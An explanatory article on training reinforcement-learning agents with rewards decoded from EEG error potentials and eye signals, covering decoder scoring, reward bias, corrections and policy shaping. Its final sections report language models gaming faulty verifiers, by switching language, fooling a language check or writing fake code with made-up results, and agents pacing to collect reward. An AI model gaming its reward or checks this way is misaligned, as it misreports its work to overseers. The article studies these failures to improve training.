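# Learning an AI agent's reward from noisy brain and body signals

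## How a brain or eye signal becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Usually a programmer writes a formula for the rewards, or a person watches the agent and presses a button when it does well. Researchers have also tried deriving the reward from the person's brain activity, eyes or pulse. A classifier, usually called the decoder, uses these signals to classify whether the person has just seen a mistake or something interesting, and its output is converted into a reward that the agent learns to increase. The most common recording method is electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

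Brain and eye signals are attractive as a source of reward because the person only has to watch. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, point out that the body produces such signals automatically, often without the person being aware of them. But decoders make a lot of mistakes. Some are random and average out with enough data. Others are systematic, meaning that the decoder consistently responds to something other than the person's judgement. More data then only teaches the agent to pursue a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the person wants.

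### Reinforcement learning

At each step the agent observes a *state* (for example, the positions of a robot arm and the obstacles), chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A good policy maximises the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The *value* of a state is the sum the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. Many algorithms learn values by repeatedly moving the predicted value of a state part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. A wrong reward therefore changes the value of one state and, through it, the values of the states that lead there.

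Writing a reward formula by hand is hard. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) note in their review, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, that it can take expert knowledge of both the task and its surroundings, and that what counts as "correct" sometimes depends on who is watching. A brain signal might supply the reward in those cases.

### One trial, from action to reward

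*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) describes a system for a robot arm that has to carry a can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. If the arm swings too close to the cereal box, a person watching notices, and within about half a second the voltage over the middle of their scalp dips and rises by a few millionths of a volt.

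Thirty-two electrodes record the voltage 1,000 times a second, and software reduces this to 256 samples a second. A filter keeps only frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles a second, which removes slow drift and much of the muscle noise. The software then cuts out a two-second window aligned to the event, which gives the decoder 32 × 512 numbers. The decoder is EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG. It outputs *p*, the estimated probability that the person perceived an error, and the reward is 1 − *p*. For example, if *p* is 0.8, the arm receives a reward of 0.2 for that moment.

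Kim's experiment tested this design with replayed EEG instead of a person watching the arm. The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which twelve people watched a robot make mistakes, and the agent received them as if someone were watching it live.

Other laboratories follow the same steps with different settings. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, first split the recording into separate sources and discarded those that looked like blinks or muscle activity. They chose these partly by eye, which no live system can do. They then kept only the stretch from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the event and classified it with linear discriminant analysis, which draws a flat boundary between the two classes. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, a study of decoders that need no data from the new user, stress that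 many offline filters use samples recorded after the moment being filtered. A live decoder doesn't have those samples, so it loses any accuracy that depends on them. They used only causal filters, which use no later samples.

Even a live system produces rewards late, because the decoder can't process a window of signal until it ends. By then the agent may have taken several more actions, so the software must assign the reward to the action that prompted the signal.

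### The signals

Most of this work relies on the error-related potential (ErrP), a change in the EEG within about a second of a person noticing an error. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list seven types of ErrP. The table shows the four that matter most for rewards, along with the other signals researchers have used.

| Signal | What sets it off | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| Response ErrP | The person's own slip in a fast task | Dip at about 80–100 ms after the response, rise at 200–500 ms |
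| Feedback ErrP | News that the person's own choice was wrong | Dip at about 230–330 ms after the news |
| Interaction ErrP | A machine does something other than what the person commanded | Rise at 200 ms, dip at 250 ms, rise at 320 ms, dip at 450 ms |
| Observation ErrP | A machine outside the person's control makes a mistake | Cursor: rise at 200 ms, dip at 260 ms, rise at 330 ms. Robot: rise at 300 ms, dip at 400 ms |
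| P300 | A rare or relevant object or event | Large rise at about 300 ms |
| Pupil dilation | Interest, effort or arousal | Starts within about half a second, peaks after one second or more |
| Gaze time | An object holds the person's attention | Fixations of a few hundred milliseconds, summed over seconds |

The observation type is the convenient one for training an agent, because the person only has to watch. But the timings of the peaks are approximate. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to match peaks to types of error and gave up, because studies with nearly the same task report different peaks at different delays.

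The P300 is a response to something that stands out, and Poole and Lee describe it as larger for rarer events. If a person is looking for a certain kind of object, a P300 suggests that one has just come into view, and the agent can receive a positive reward for finding it. However, the P300 also occurs with surprise, and a similar wave often forms part of the ErrP, so it is not always clear whether a decoder is detecting disapproval or only surprise.

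Eye signals need only a camera, but they are slow and have their own confounds. Interest or mental effort usually widens the pupil by half a millimetre or less, while a change in brightness can alter it by several millimetres, so the pupil's response to a dark object on the screen can be mistaken for interest. Gaze time is easier to measure but also ambiguous, because people look for a long time both at things they like and at things they can't make out.

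### Why one trial is hard to read

The clean ErrP in a textbook figure is an average over hundreds of trials. In Yasuhara and Nambu's study, the late positive peak at the crown of the head averaged 11.4 microvolts after an error and 6.7 after a correct movement. That difference of 4.7 microvolts was the same size as the standard deviation of the error peak between participants. The recording also picks up unrelated brain activity, and blinks and clenched jaws produce voltages many times larger than the ErrP. The signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the response compared with all other activity in the recording) is therefore poor. Averaging a hundred trials would cut unrelated noise about tenfold, but the reward has to be computed from a single trial.

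Researchers working offline can also discard bad trials. Yasuhara and Nambu excluded 22.6% of theirs because of poor signal, stray muscle activity or a ball that had rolled out of place in the participants' second task. An agent in live training would either get a reward based on that bad data or get no reward for those moments.

The response itself also varies. To give artificial EEG a realistic spread, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024), in *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, let the height, width and delay of each peak vary by 20% and shifted the whole wave by up to 100 milliseconds from trial to trial, a large shift for a wave whose peaks lie 50 to 130 milliseconds apart. The response also changes within a session. Thirteen of Yasuhara and Nambu's participants did the same task at the start and at the end, and their early dip came at 224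 milliseconds the first time and 196 the last. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, report in their review that heavy mental workload and boredom both shrink the ErrP, which is a problem for a method that asks people to watch a robot fail repeatedly. The recorded signal also changes from day to day because the cap sits slightly differently and the electrodes make better or worse contact.

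### Calibration

A decoder needs labelled examples to learn what an error looks like in a given person's EEG. In the standard procedure, the experimenter programs the machine to err on a known share of trials, usually 20–30%, while the person watches or plays. Each EEG window goes into the training set with the label "error" or "correct". The procedure takes 20 to 30 minutes, and people find it dull.

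The label records what the machine did, so if the participant looked away when the machine made a mistake, the window is still labelled "error" even though it contains no error response. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking people to press a button whenever they saw a mistake, and used the presses as labels. These labels reflect what the person perceived, but every error trial then includes a hand movement.

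Calibrating the decoder at an error rate of 20–30% may also prepare it for the wrong conditions, because an untrained agent can be wrong most of the time. If part of the ErrP behaves like a P300 and shrinks as errors become more common, responses early in training will be weaker than those recorded during calibration.

The alternative is a generic decoder, trained on other people. The 2024 study by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues collects comparisons of the two. In an experiment by Schonleitner and colleagues with twelve people, personal decoders reached a balanced accuracy of 88.3% and generic ones 72.7% (the next part defines the measure). Updating the generic decoder with labelled trials from the new person raised its accuracy to 84.3%, while updating it on its own guesses lowered it to 68.5%, presumably because it was learning from its own mistakes. However, Lopes-Dias and colleagues found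 no significant difference between personal and generic decoders in fifteen people, and people whose personal decoder was poor sometimes did better with the generic one.

### Scoring a decoder

Published accuracies are easy to misread. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 moves, 900 right and 100 wrong, and a decoder labels every move "correct" regardless of the EEG. Its *accuracy*, the share of all trials it classifies correctly, is 90%, but it misses every error, and an agent trained on its output gets the same reward for every move.

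Suppose a decoder detects 80 of the 100 errors, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 correct moves as errors, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%.

| Measure | Always "correct" | TPR 80%, FPR 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| F1 for errors | 0 | 0.44 |
| AUC (yes/no output) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Decoder margin J | 0 | 0.60 |

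When errors are rare, a decoder that always outputs "correct" can beat a useful one on plain accuracy. *Balanced accuracy* fixes this by averaging the hit rate on errors and the hit rate on correct actions, so a decoder that ignores one class cannot score above 50%. *Intracranial Error Detection via Deep Learning* (2018) recommends this average for error decoding because errors are the rarer class in realistic use. Its participants averaged 212 correct trials and 51 errors, so always outputting "correct" would have given about 81% plain accuracy. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* instead keeps plain accuracy but compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

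*F1* is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of real errors the decoder found) and precision (the share of its alarms that were real), so a low value for either lowers it. The working decoder has good recall, but 180 of its 260 alarms are false, so its F1 is only 0.44. F1 also depends on which class counts as the event, and is close to meaningless if that class isn't stated. If "correct" is the event, the useless decoder scores 0.95.

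The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to decoders that give each trial a score without setting a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error trial scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Wyman and Hirshfield use it, and *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) uses it for two-class tasks. The AUC is useful for comparing decoders, but it doesn't measure how many wrong penalties an agent will receive, because that depends on the cut-off the designer chooses.

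The last row shows the decoder margin J, which is TPR minus FPR. This equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. When J is zero, the decoder's output carries no information about errors.

Other measures can also overstate how well a decoder works. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) tested a generic decoder live and reports detection in 67.2% of error trials for participants with a spinal cord injury and 71.1% for controls. A trial counted as detected if the decoder fired at least once in the 1.5 seconds after the error, even if it had given a false alarm before the error. The study's true positive rate, a stricter measure, was lower.

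### What the agent does with the decoded signal

In many systems the decoded signal is the only reward, so the agent has nothing to check the decoder against. The most common scheme tabulated in the 2022 review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues gives the agent +1 if the decoder finds no error and −1 if it finds one. Some designers used 0 or −0.25 instead of −1. Iturrate and colleagues tried a graded version with two volunteers, in which a small error gave −0.5 and a large one −1.

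Kim instead adds the neural reward, 1 − *p* multiplied by a weight, to a task reward. The task reward is positive when the arm delivers the can and negative when it hits an obstacle. Adding an extra term to speed up learning is called reward shaping. It helps most when the task reward is sparse, arriving only at rare events such as success or a collision, because the agent otherwise goes thousands of steps with almost nothing to learn from. The larger the weight, the further a bad decoder can pull the agent away from the task.

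The brain signal can also guide exploration without being part of the reward. Akinola and colleagues, whose navigation robot appears in the same review, gave the robot +100 for reaching the target, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step, with no term for the ErrP. They used the decoded errors to guide which actions the robot tried while it was still learning. A poor decoder in this role mainly wastes time, since the task's reward still separates good routes from bad ones.

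### How accurate decoders are on robot errors

Achanccaray and colleagues found thirteen studies of error detection in human–robot collaboration, all done in laboratories, with average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest accuracy comes from a test with only two participants, and the highest from a study in which a robot learned the meaning of gestures. In most of the studies, the robot erred on 20–35% of trials. A decoder that never reports an error would then be 65–80% accurate, so an accuracy of 75% doesn't by itself show whether a decoder can detect errors.

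Kim reports 70–90% for most of the twelve people in the replayed recordings, using decoders trained on the other eleven. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) appear to use the same public dataset as Kim, so all three works would be based on the same twelve people.

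Liu and colleagues report the best recent figures, from twelve participants who watched an agent move through a maze on a screen. With vision alone, the decoders reached 79–82%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose to 91% when a tone and a vibration matched the agent's mistake or success. The 91% may be inflated, because the windows for error trials were centred on the participant's button press and those for correct trials on the agent's arrival at a junction. The decoder could therefore have picked up the hand movement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. The tone and vibration came at the junction, so they also fell at different points in the two kinds of window, which may have given the decoder another clue unrelated to noticing an error. In an earlier robot-arm study, included in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues, adding vibration did not improve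 accuracy, which was 60% with vision alone and 59% with vibration added.

Yasuhara and Nambu achieved a balanced accuracy of 67.6% at best in detecting interaction errors while participants tried to steer a cursor by imagining hand movements. Balanced accuracy dropped to 60.7% when they applied a decoder trained on that task alone to people who were also balancing a heavy ball on a board. For someone sitting still and watching a robot, 70–80% accuracy on a single trial is a reasonable expectation in 2026, though the meaning of that figure depends on which accuracy measure is used.

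## What false positives and false negatives do to the reward

A decoder that is right on 70–80% of single trials gives the agent the wrong reward for 20–30% of its moves. These errors mostly slow learning if the decoder's true and false positive rates are the same for every action, but if the rates vary between actions, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour however long it trains.

### The gap between a correct and a wrong action

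Suppose the agent receives −1 whenever an error detector fires and +1 whenever it doesn't. A correct action sets off the detector with probability FPR, so its expected reward is

(1 − FPR) × (+1) + FPR × (−1) = 1 − 2FPR.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 when the decoder detects an error and +1 otherwise. A correct action triggers a detection with probability FPR, the false positive rate, so its expected reward is 1 − 2FPR. A wrong action triggers one with probability TPR, the true positive rate, so its expected reward is 1 − 2TPR. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference of 2(TPR − FPR), or 2J, where J is the decoder margin.

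A perfect decoder has J = 1 and a gap of 2. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, a correct action earns +0.6 on average and a wrong one −0.6, so the gap is 1.2. At J = 0, both actions earn the same on average, so the agent has nothing to learn from. If J is negative, for instance because a software bug has swapped the labels, wrong actions earn more on average than correct ones.

If the two possible rewards differ by *d*, the gap is *d* × J. For example, a car that receives +3 or −1 depending on its passenger's interest has a gap of 4J. A larger *d* doesn't make the two actions easier to tell apart, because the random scatter grows by the same factor.

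Both expected rewards fit into one formula. If the true reward r* is +1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one, then

expected decoded reward = J × r* + (1 − TPR − FPR).

The average decoded reward is 1 − 2FPR when the true reward r* is +1, and 1 − 2TPR when r* is −1. The decoder therefore multiplies the true reward by J and adds a constant, on average. As long as J is above zero and the error rates are equal everywhere, the better of two single actions still has the higher average decoded reward.

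### The constant, and tasks the agent can prolong

The constant 1 − TPR − FPR is zero only if the detector is equally reliable on correct and wrong actions. A cautious detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% has a constant of +0.3, and a sensitive one with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40% has a constant of −0.3. Both have a J of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 75%.

In a task with a fixed number of steps, the constant adds the same total to every policy's reward, so it doesn't change their ranking. But many robot tasks end when the robot reaches its target, so the robot's choices determine how many rewards it collects.

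A robot trained with the cautious detector earns 0.8 on average for a step towards its target and −0.2 for a step away. If it starts five moves from the target, going straight there earns about 4 in total. Stepping forwards and then backwards earns 0.6 per pair of steps, although the true rewards would cancel out. The robot can repeat this forever, which is worth about 30 with a discount factor of 0.99. Unless reaching the target carries a large reward of its own, the best policy under the decoded reward is to keep pacing and never reach the target.

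The sensitive detector has the opposite effect. Its expected rewards are 0.2 for a correct step and −0.8 for a wrong one, so a half-trained robot that still errs on 30% of its steps loses 0.1 per step on average, when the true reward would have been +0.4. If a collision ends the episode, the robot can get a higher total reward by colliding early than by carrying on. Using rewards of 0 and −1 instead of +1 and −1 always pushes the agent towards short episodes, because no step can have a reward above zero. This helps if the episode ends only when the agent reaches the target, but it does harm if the episode can end in other ways.

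In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) trained agents on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a program in place of a human teacher and added its feedback to the game's own reward. When the feedback was infrequent or often wrong, the agent could get stuck in an infinite loop. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost came near. In Frogger, they had to cut the size of the feedback reward to 1 to prevent looping.

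Their simulated teacher was equally reliable on right and wrong moves, so the constant was zero and can't explain these loops. More likely, the teacher praised a step forward and then gave no feedback, or the wrong feedback, on the step back, so the rewards around the loop no longer cancelled. Reward shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if those rewards cancel, which requires each extra reward to equal a fixed score for the state the agent enters minus a fixed score for the state it leaves. Feedback from a noisy decoder doesn't meet that condition.

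### The cost in data

Even when the better action has the higher expected reward, each trial returns only +1 or −1, so the agent needs many trials to find out which action is better. If the decoder is equally reliable on both kinds of action, their average rewards are +J and −J and each reward has a variance of 1 − J². Suppose the agent must detect the difference 80% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of declaring one action better when the two are in fact equal. The standard formula for comparing two averages then gives

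trials per action ≈ 3.09 × (1 − J²) / J².

| Balanced accuracy | J | Trials per action, rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 17 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 75 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 307 |

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is too optimistic when there are only two or six trials. For weak decoders it is accurate enough, and the number of trials needed grows roughly as 1/J², so halving J quadruples the number. Small losses of accuracy near chance therefore require many more trials. The drop from 67.6% to 60.7% in Yasuhara and Nambu's ball-balancing test would raise the requirement from 22 trials per action to 65.

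These figures are for one pair of actions in one situation. A grid of 25 squares with four moves on each has 100 combinations, so testing all of them with a 60% decoder would take 7,500 judgements. At one move every two seconds, the person would have to watch for just over four hours, compared with under an hour for a 70% decoder. A real agent can need fewer judgements if it abandons bad moves early and generalises from one square to another, but it can also need more because a move's value depends on later squares whose values are uncertain.

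Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, derived the same dependence for a multi-step task. They studied a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and assumed the agent could sample any action in any state at will. They proved that random reward errors multiply the number of samples needed by at most a factor of order 1/J². (Their formula uses the determinant of the table of error probabilities, which equals J when there are two possible rewards.) This upper limit assumes idealised sampling, so it doesn't predict how long a particular experiment will take.

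Simulations with deliberately unreliable feedback are consistent with this. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), feedback that was right 80% of the time greatly improved learning even if the agent received it on only 1% of steps. When feedback was right 55% of the time, agents that used it as an extra reward learned no faster than agents without feedback, even if they received it on every step.

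### Why a good agent is punished mostly by mistake

In the earlier example, with a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20% and 10% of moves wrong, about 69% of the decoder's alarms were false. With the same decoder, this share rises as the agent improves, because there are fewer real errors to detect. If half the moves are wrong, 20% of alarms are false, but if only 1% are wrong, 96% are false.

False alarms that fall equally on all correct actions don't change which action has the higher expected reward, so an agent that averages over all its experience can cope with them. Many agents instead move each estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest reward, so that they can adapt if conditions change. Recent detection mistakes therefore always affect their estimates.

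Suppose that fraction is 10% and the agent keeps trying both a correct and a wrong action. With a balanced accuracy of 60%, the wrong action will have the higher estimated value about 10% of the time, no matter how long training lasts. At 80%, this almost never happens. Shrinking the fraction over time solves the problem but makes the agent slow to respond if the person's brain signals or preferences change.

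Judging a training run by the number of alarms can also be misleading. Once the agent is good, the alarm rate settles close to the FPR. With this decoder, an agent that makes fewer than 2% wrong moves would still trigger alarms on 21% of its moves, and an experimenter who sees that rate might wrongly conclude that the agent is failing.

### When error rates differ between actions

All of this assumes that the decoder is equally reliable for every wrong action and for every correct one. This is doubtful for brain signals, because people react more strongly to some errors than others and also react to surprising events that aren't errors.

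If a robot arm passes slightly too close to a cereal box, the movement is wrong but subtle, and the decoder might flag it 25% of the time. If the arm instead swerves abruptly around the box, the movement is correct but startling, and the decoder might flag it 40% of the time. The expected reward is then 1 − 2 × 0.25 = +0.5 for the wrong movement and 1 − 2 × 0.40 = +0.2 for the correct one, so the agent will learn to pass too close to the box.

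More data makes this worse. After about 118 trials of each movement, the agent would meet the table's statistical standard (5% and 80%) for the wrong conclusion.

The problem wouldn't show in the decoder's overall score. Suppose 90% of wrong movements are blatant and the decoder flags 80% of them, while 90% of correct movements are unremarkable and it flags 18% of them. If the other wrong movements are the subtle ones and the other correct movements are the startling ones, the overall TPR is 74.5%, the overall FPR is 20.2% and the balanced accuracy is 77%, which is good by the standards of the field.

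In general, the agent prefers whichever action the decoder flags less often, and a positive average J doesn't guarantee that this action is correct. To check, an experimenter has to measure the flag rate separately for each type of action, as researchers have done with grid games. This takes far more labelled trials than measuring overall accuracy, and the rare types of action are the hardest to measure.

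### Correcting the reward

If the experimenter knows TPR and FPR, they can reverse the average effect of the errors. Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a *surrogate reward*, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. For the +1/−1 scheme, the surrogate is the observed reward minus the constant, divided by J:

- detector doesn't fire: (TPR + FPR) / J
- detector fires: −(2 − TPR − FPR) / J

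For the cautious detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, the surrogate rewards are +1.4 and −2.6. A correct action now earns 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.1 × 2.6 = +1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.4 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 2.6 = −1, so the agent no longer gains reward on average by pacing back and forth. Wang and colleagues also proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the best policy under the usual conditions on the learning rate. Across five Atari video games, they report average scores 84.6% higher with 10% reward errors and 80.8% higher with 30%.

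Correcting the reward for decoder errors increases its variance. When the true reward is +1 or −1, a symmetric decoder with 60% balanced accuracy gives surrogate rewards of +5 and −5, and one with 55% gives +10 and −10. The variance at 55% is 99, and it grows without limit as J approaches zero. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the surrogate with the uncorrected reward, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

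The correction removes the constant and restores the scale, but it adds no information about what the person thought, so it can't reduce the number of trials needed. Scale is irrelevant if the decoded signal is the only reward, but it matters when a designer adds the signal to a task reward. Without the correction, the signal from a decoder with J = 0.4 has only 40% of the influence the designer intended when choosing its weight.

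The experimenter also needs good estimates of both rates, but calibration sessions are short. With 60 errors and 200 correct trials, the standard error of J is about 0.07 for a decoder near chance. If the true J is 0.1, the 95% interval for the estimate runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so the experimenter can't be sure of the correction's sign or size. Overestimating the decoder's error rates is more harmful than underestimating them, because it makes the divisor J too small. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested this with language models by giving the correction the wrong rates. The correction held up well when they understated the noise and got worse as they overstated it.

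Wang and colleagues also show how to estimate the false positive and false negative rates during training, without calibration. The agent collects repeated rewards for the same action in the same state, combines them into a best guess at the true reward, and counts how often individual rewards disagree with that guess. This works only if the true reward for that action is always the same and the decoder is usually right about it. The second condition would fail for a subtle error that the decoder flags only 25% of the time. The agent would guess that the action was correct and count the decoder's accurate flags as false alarms.

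The surrogate doesn't correct for unequal error rates either. With the decoder's overall error rates, it changes the rewards in the example of the arm and the cereal box from +0.5 and +0.2 to about +0.82 and +0.27. The wrong movement still gets the higher reward, now by a wider margin.

### Policy shaping

The agent can treat the signal as evidence about which action is best instead of converting it into a reward. According to Poole and Lee, human feedback can change the reward, the estimated value of an action, or the policy itself. Changing the policy is called *policy shaping*, and Griffith and colleagues' algorithm for it is named Advise.

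Advise assumes that each piece of feedback is right with probability C. For an action in a given state, it counts the "right" labels, subtracts the "wrong" ones and calls the result Δ. If the action was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.6 and Δ is 5, the probability is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.0778 / 0.0880, or about 0.88. If C is 0.5, the formula returns 0.5 whatever the labels are, so a useless decoder has no influence. If C is 0.8, a Δ of only 2 gives 0.94.

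Advise then multiplies this probability by the one the agent has learned from its own rewards, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the agent's own rewards give action A a 30% chance of being the best and action B a 70% chance. If the feedback gives A 88% and B 12%, the combined probability for A is 76%. As the agent gains experience, poor feedback matters less.

Policy shaping avoids the lingering problem because labels never enter the sum of rewards, so the agent can't collect them by wandering around. However, it still needs more data when labels are noisy. With C = 0.6, Δ grows by only 0.2 per label on average for a correct action, so it takes about 25 labels to reach 5. For weak decoders, the evidence in each label is proportional to J², so the number of labels needed again scales as 1/J².

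Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping in Frogger and Pac-Man. The results below are on a scale where 0 is the unaided learner's score and 1 is the maximum possible score. When feedback came after half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored 0.22 in Frogger and reward shaping scored 0.05. In Pac-Man, reward shaping scored 0.17 and Advise 0.13, but the difference was within the spread between runs. With perfect feedback after every move, Advise scored clearly higher in both games.

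All these results came from a simulated teacher that made independent random errors. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that later work validated the method with human trainers. But they gave deliberate feedback, which is easier to interpret than a brain signal.

The designer has to supply a value for C. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 but the true value was 0.8, the algorithm learned about as slowly as with no feedback. Setting C to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but they warn that overestimating C can also make the agent settle on a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended the idea to tasks with too many states to count labels for each one. They trained a neural network to infer from the noisy labels whether an action was actually correct.

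A single C also assumes that the decoder is equally reliable on correct and wrong actions. If it isn't, the formula is easy to extend. For the cautious detector, silence is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, while an alarm is six times as likely after a wrong one, so an alarm should count for more than a silence. But no fixed pair of rates helps with the subtle error that the decoder flags 25% of the time. Twenty labels of that error would include about 15 "right" and 5 "wrong", so Δ would be 10. With C set to 0.7, Advise would assign a probability of more than 99.9% to the action being correct.

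### Evidence from faulty checkers of language models

Most of the recent theory about rewards with false positives and false negatives comes from research on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a maths or programming question, and an automatic checker (the *verifier*) gives each a score of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. The checker may give a false negative, such as rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", or a false positive, such as passing a faulty program because the tests are too easy.

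The terms are reversed for a verifier, because its positive is a reward and an error detector's positive is a penalty. A verifier's false positive, which rewards a wrong answer, therefore corresponds to an error detector's miss, and its false negative, which withholds the reward from a correct answer, corresponds to a false alarm. J is the same either way, and Cai and colleagues derived the same relationship as for the error detector, with the expected reward equal to J times the true reward plus a constant. The constant does no harm in their setting because each answer earns one reward regardless of its length, and subtracting the group average removes the constant anyway.

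Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the share of wrong answers, *w*, changes during this kind of training:

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The other factors are positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, so the outcome depends on the sign of J. Wrong answers gradually disappear if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. If J is zero, nothing improves. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point at J = 0 when they flipped scores at random in experiments on Python programming.

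In this model, random errors slow learning but don't change its end point. At J = 0.5, training takes about twice as long as with a perfect verifier. The factor is 1/J instead of 1/J² because the equation describes the average update and leaves out the random scatter around it. Leaving out the scatter is reasonable with many thousands of scored answers, but much less reasonable with a few hundred brain responses. If the verifier rejects any correct answers, the equation also predicts that the share of wrong answers late in training falls as 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time. At that stage nearly all low scores are mistakes, just as nearly all alarms are false for a robot that rarely makes mistakes.

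Experiments with random errors mostly agree with the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A 40% flip rate gives J = 0.2, the same as a brain decoder with a balanced accuracy of 60%. But another model collapsed at a 30% flip rate, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also report that random errors lower the final score when the training budget is fixed, or when the algorithm penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.

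There is some evidence that rewarding wrong answers is worse than rejecting correct ones. At J = 0.3, a programming model scored 14.6 when most verifier errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. This would favor a sensitive setting for an error detector, so that it misses few errors. However, a sensitive setting makes the constant negative, so it could backfire in a task the robot can cut short.

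Many of the reassuring results assume that the verifier's errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, used new random errors each time the model met a question, and it states that its controlled tests don't model persistent blind spots. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that follow a pattern. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, and the verifier worked perfectly except for one deliberate flaw at a time.

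When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then caught up. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and the other found a way to fool the language check. Accepting certain wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy stopped rising early in training. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

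Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities: how often the model uses the rewarded pattern before training, and the *conditional advantage*, which is whether answers with that pattern tend to be better than average. Training collapses when the pattern is common and goes with bad answers. It plateaus when the pattern goes with good answers, because soon every answer earns the full reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. The overall error rate was a poor guide to how well training worked. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet the models trained with it did worse.

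Persistent errors don't always do this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on the same programming tasks with either the original weak tests or a much larger set. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. Still, after 400 training steps the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. Wrongly rewarded programs didn't become more common during training. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

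The most useful lesson for brain-decoded rewards is to look for wrong movements that people consistently fail to react to. The robot receives close to the full reward for such a movement, so training does not discourage it. The risk is greatest if the robot already makes that movement often at the start of training. If people instead consistently react to a correct movement as though it were wrong, the robot can usually find another correct movement, as the language models found another format.

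Standard corrections offer limited protection. Cai and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, while accepting 20% of wrong ones. J was positive for every format, but uncorrected training lowered the model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6. With either of two corrections, including the surrogate reward, the score rose to about 31 or 32, even though both assumed constant error rates. But Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a correction failed despite having the true error rates, when the wrong answers in the answer key came from the model's own mistakes. They found no test of either correction against errors that the model can learn to trigger.

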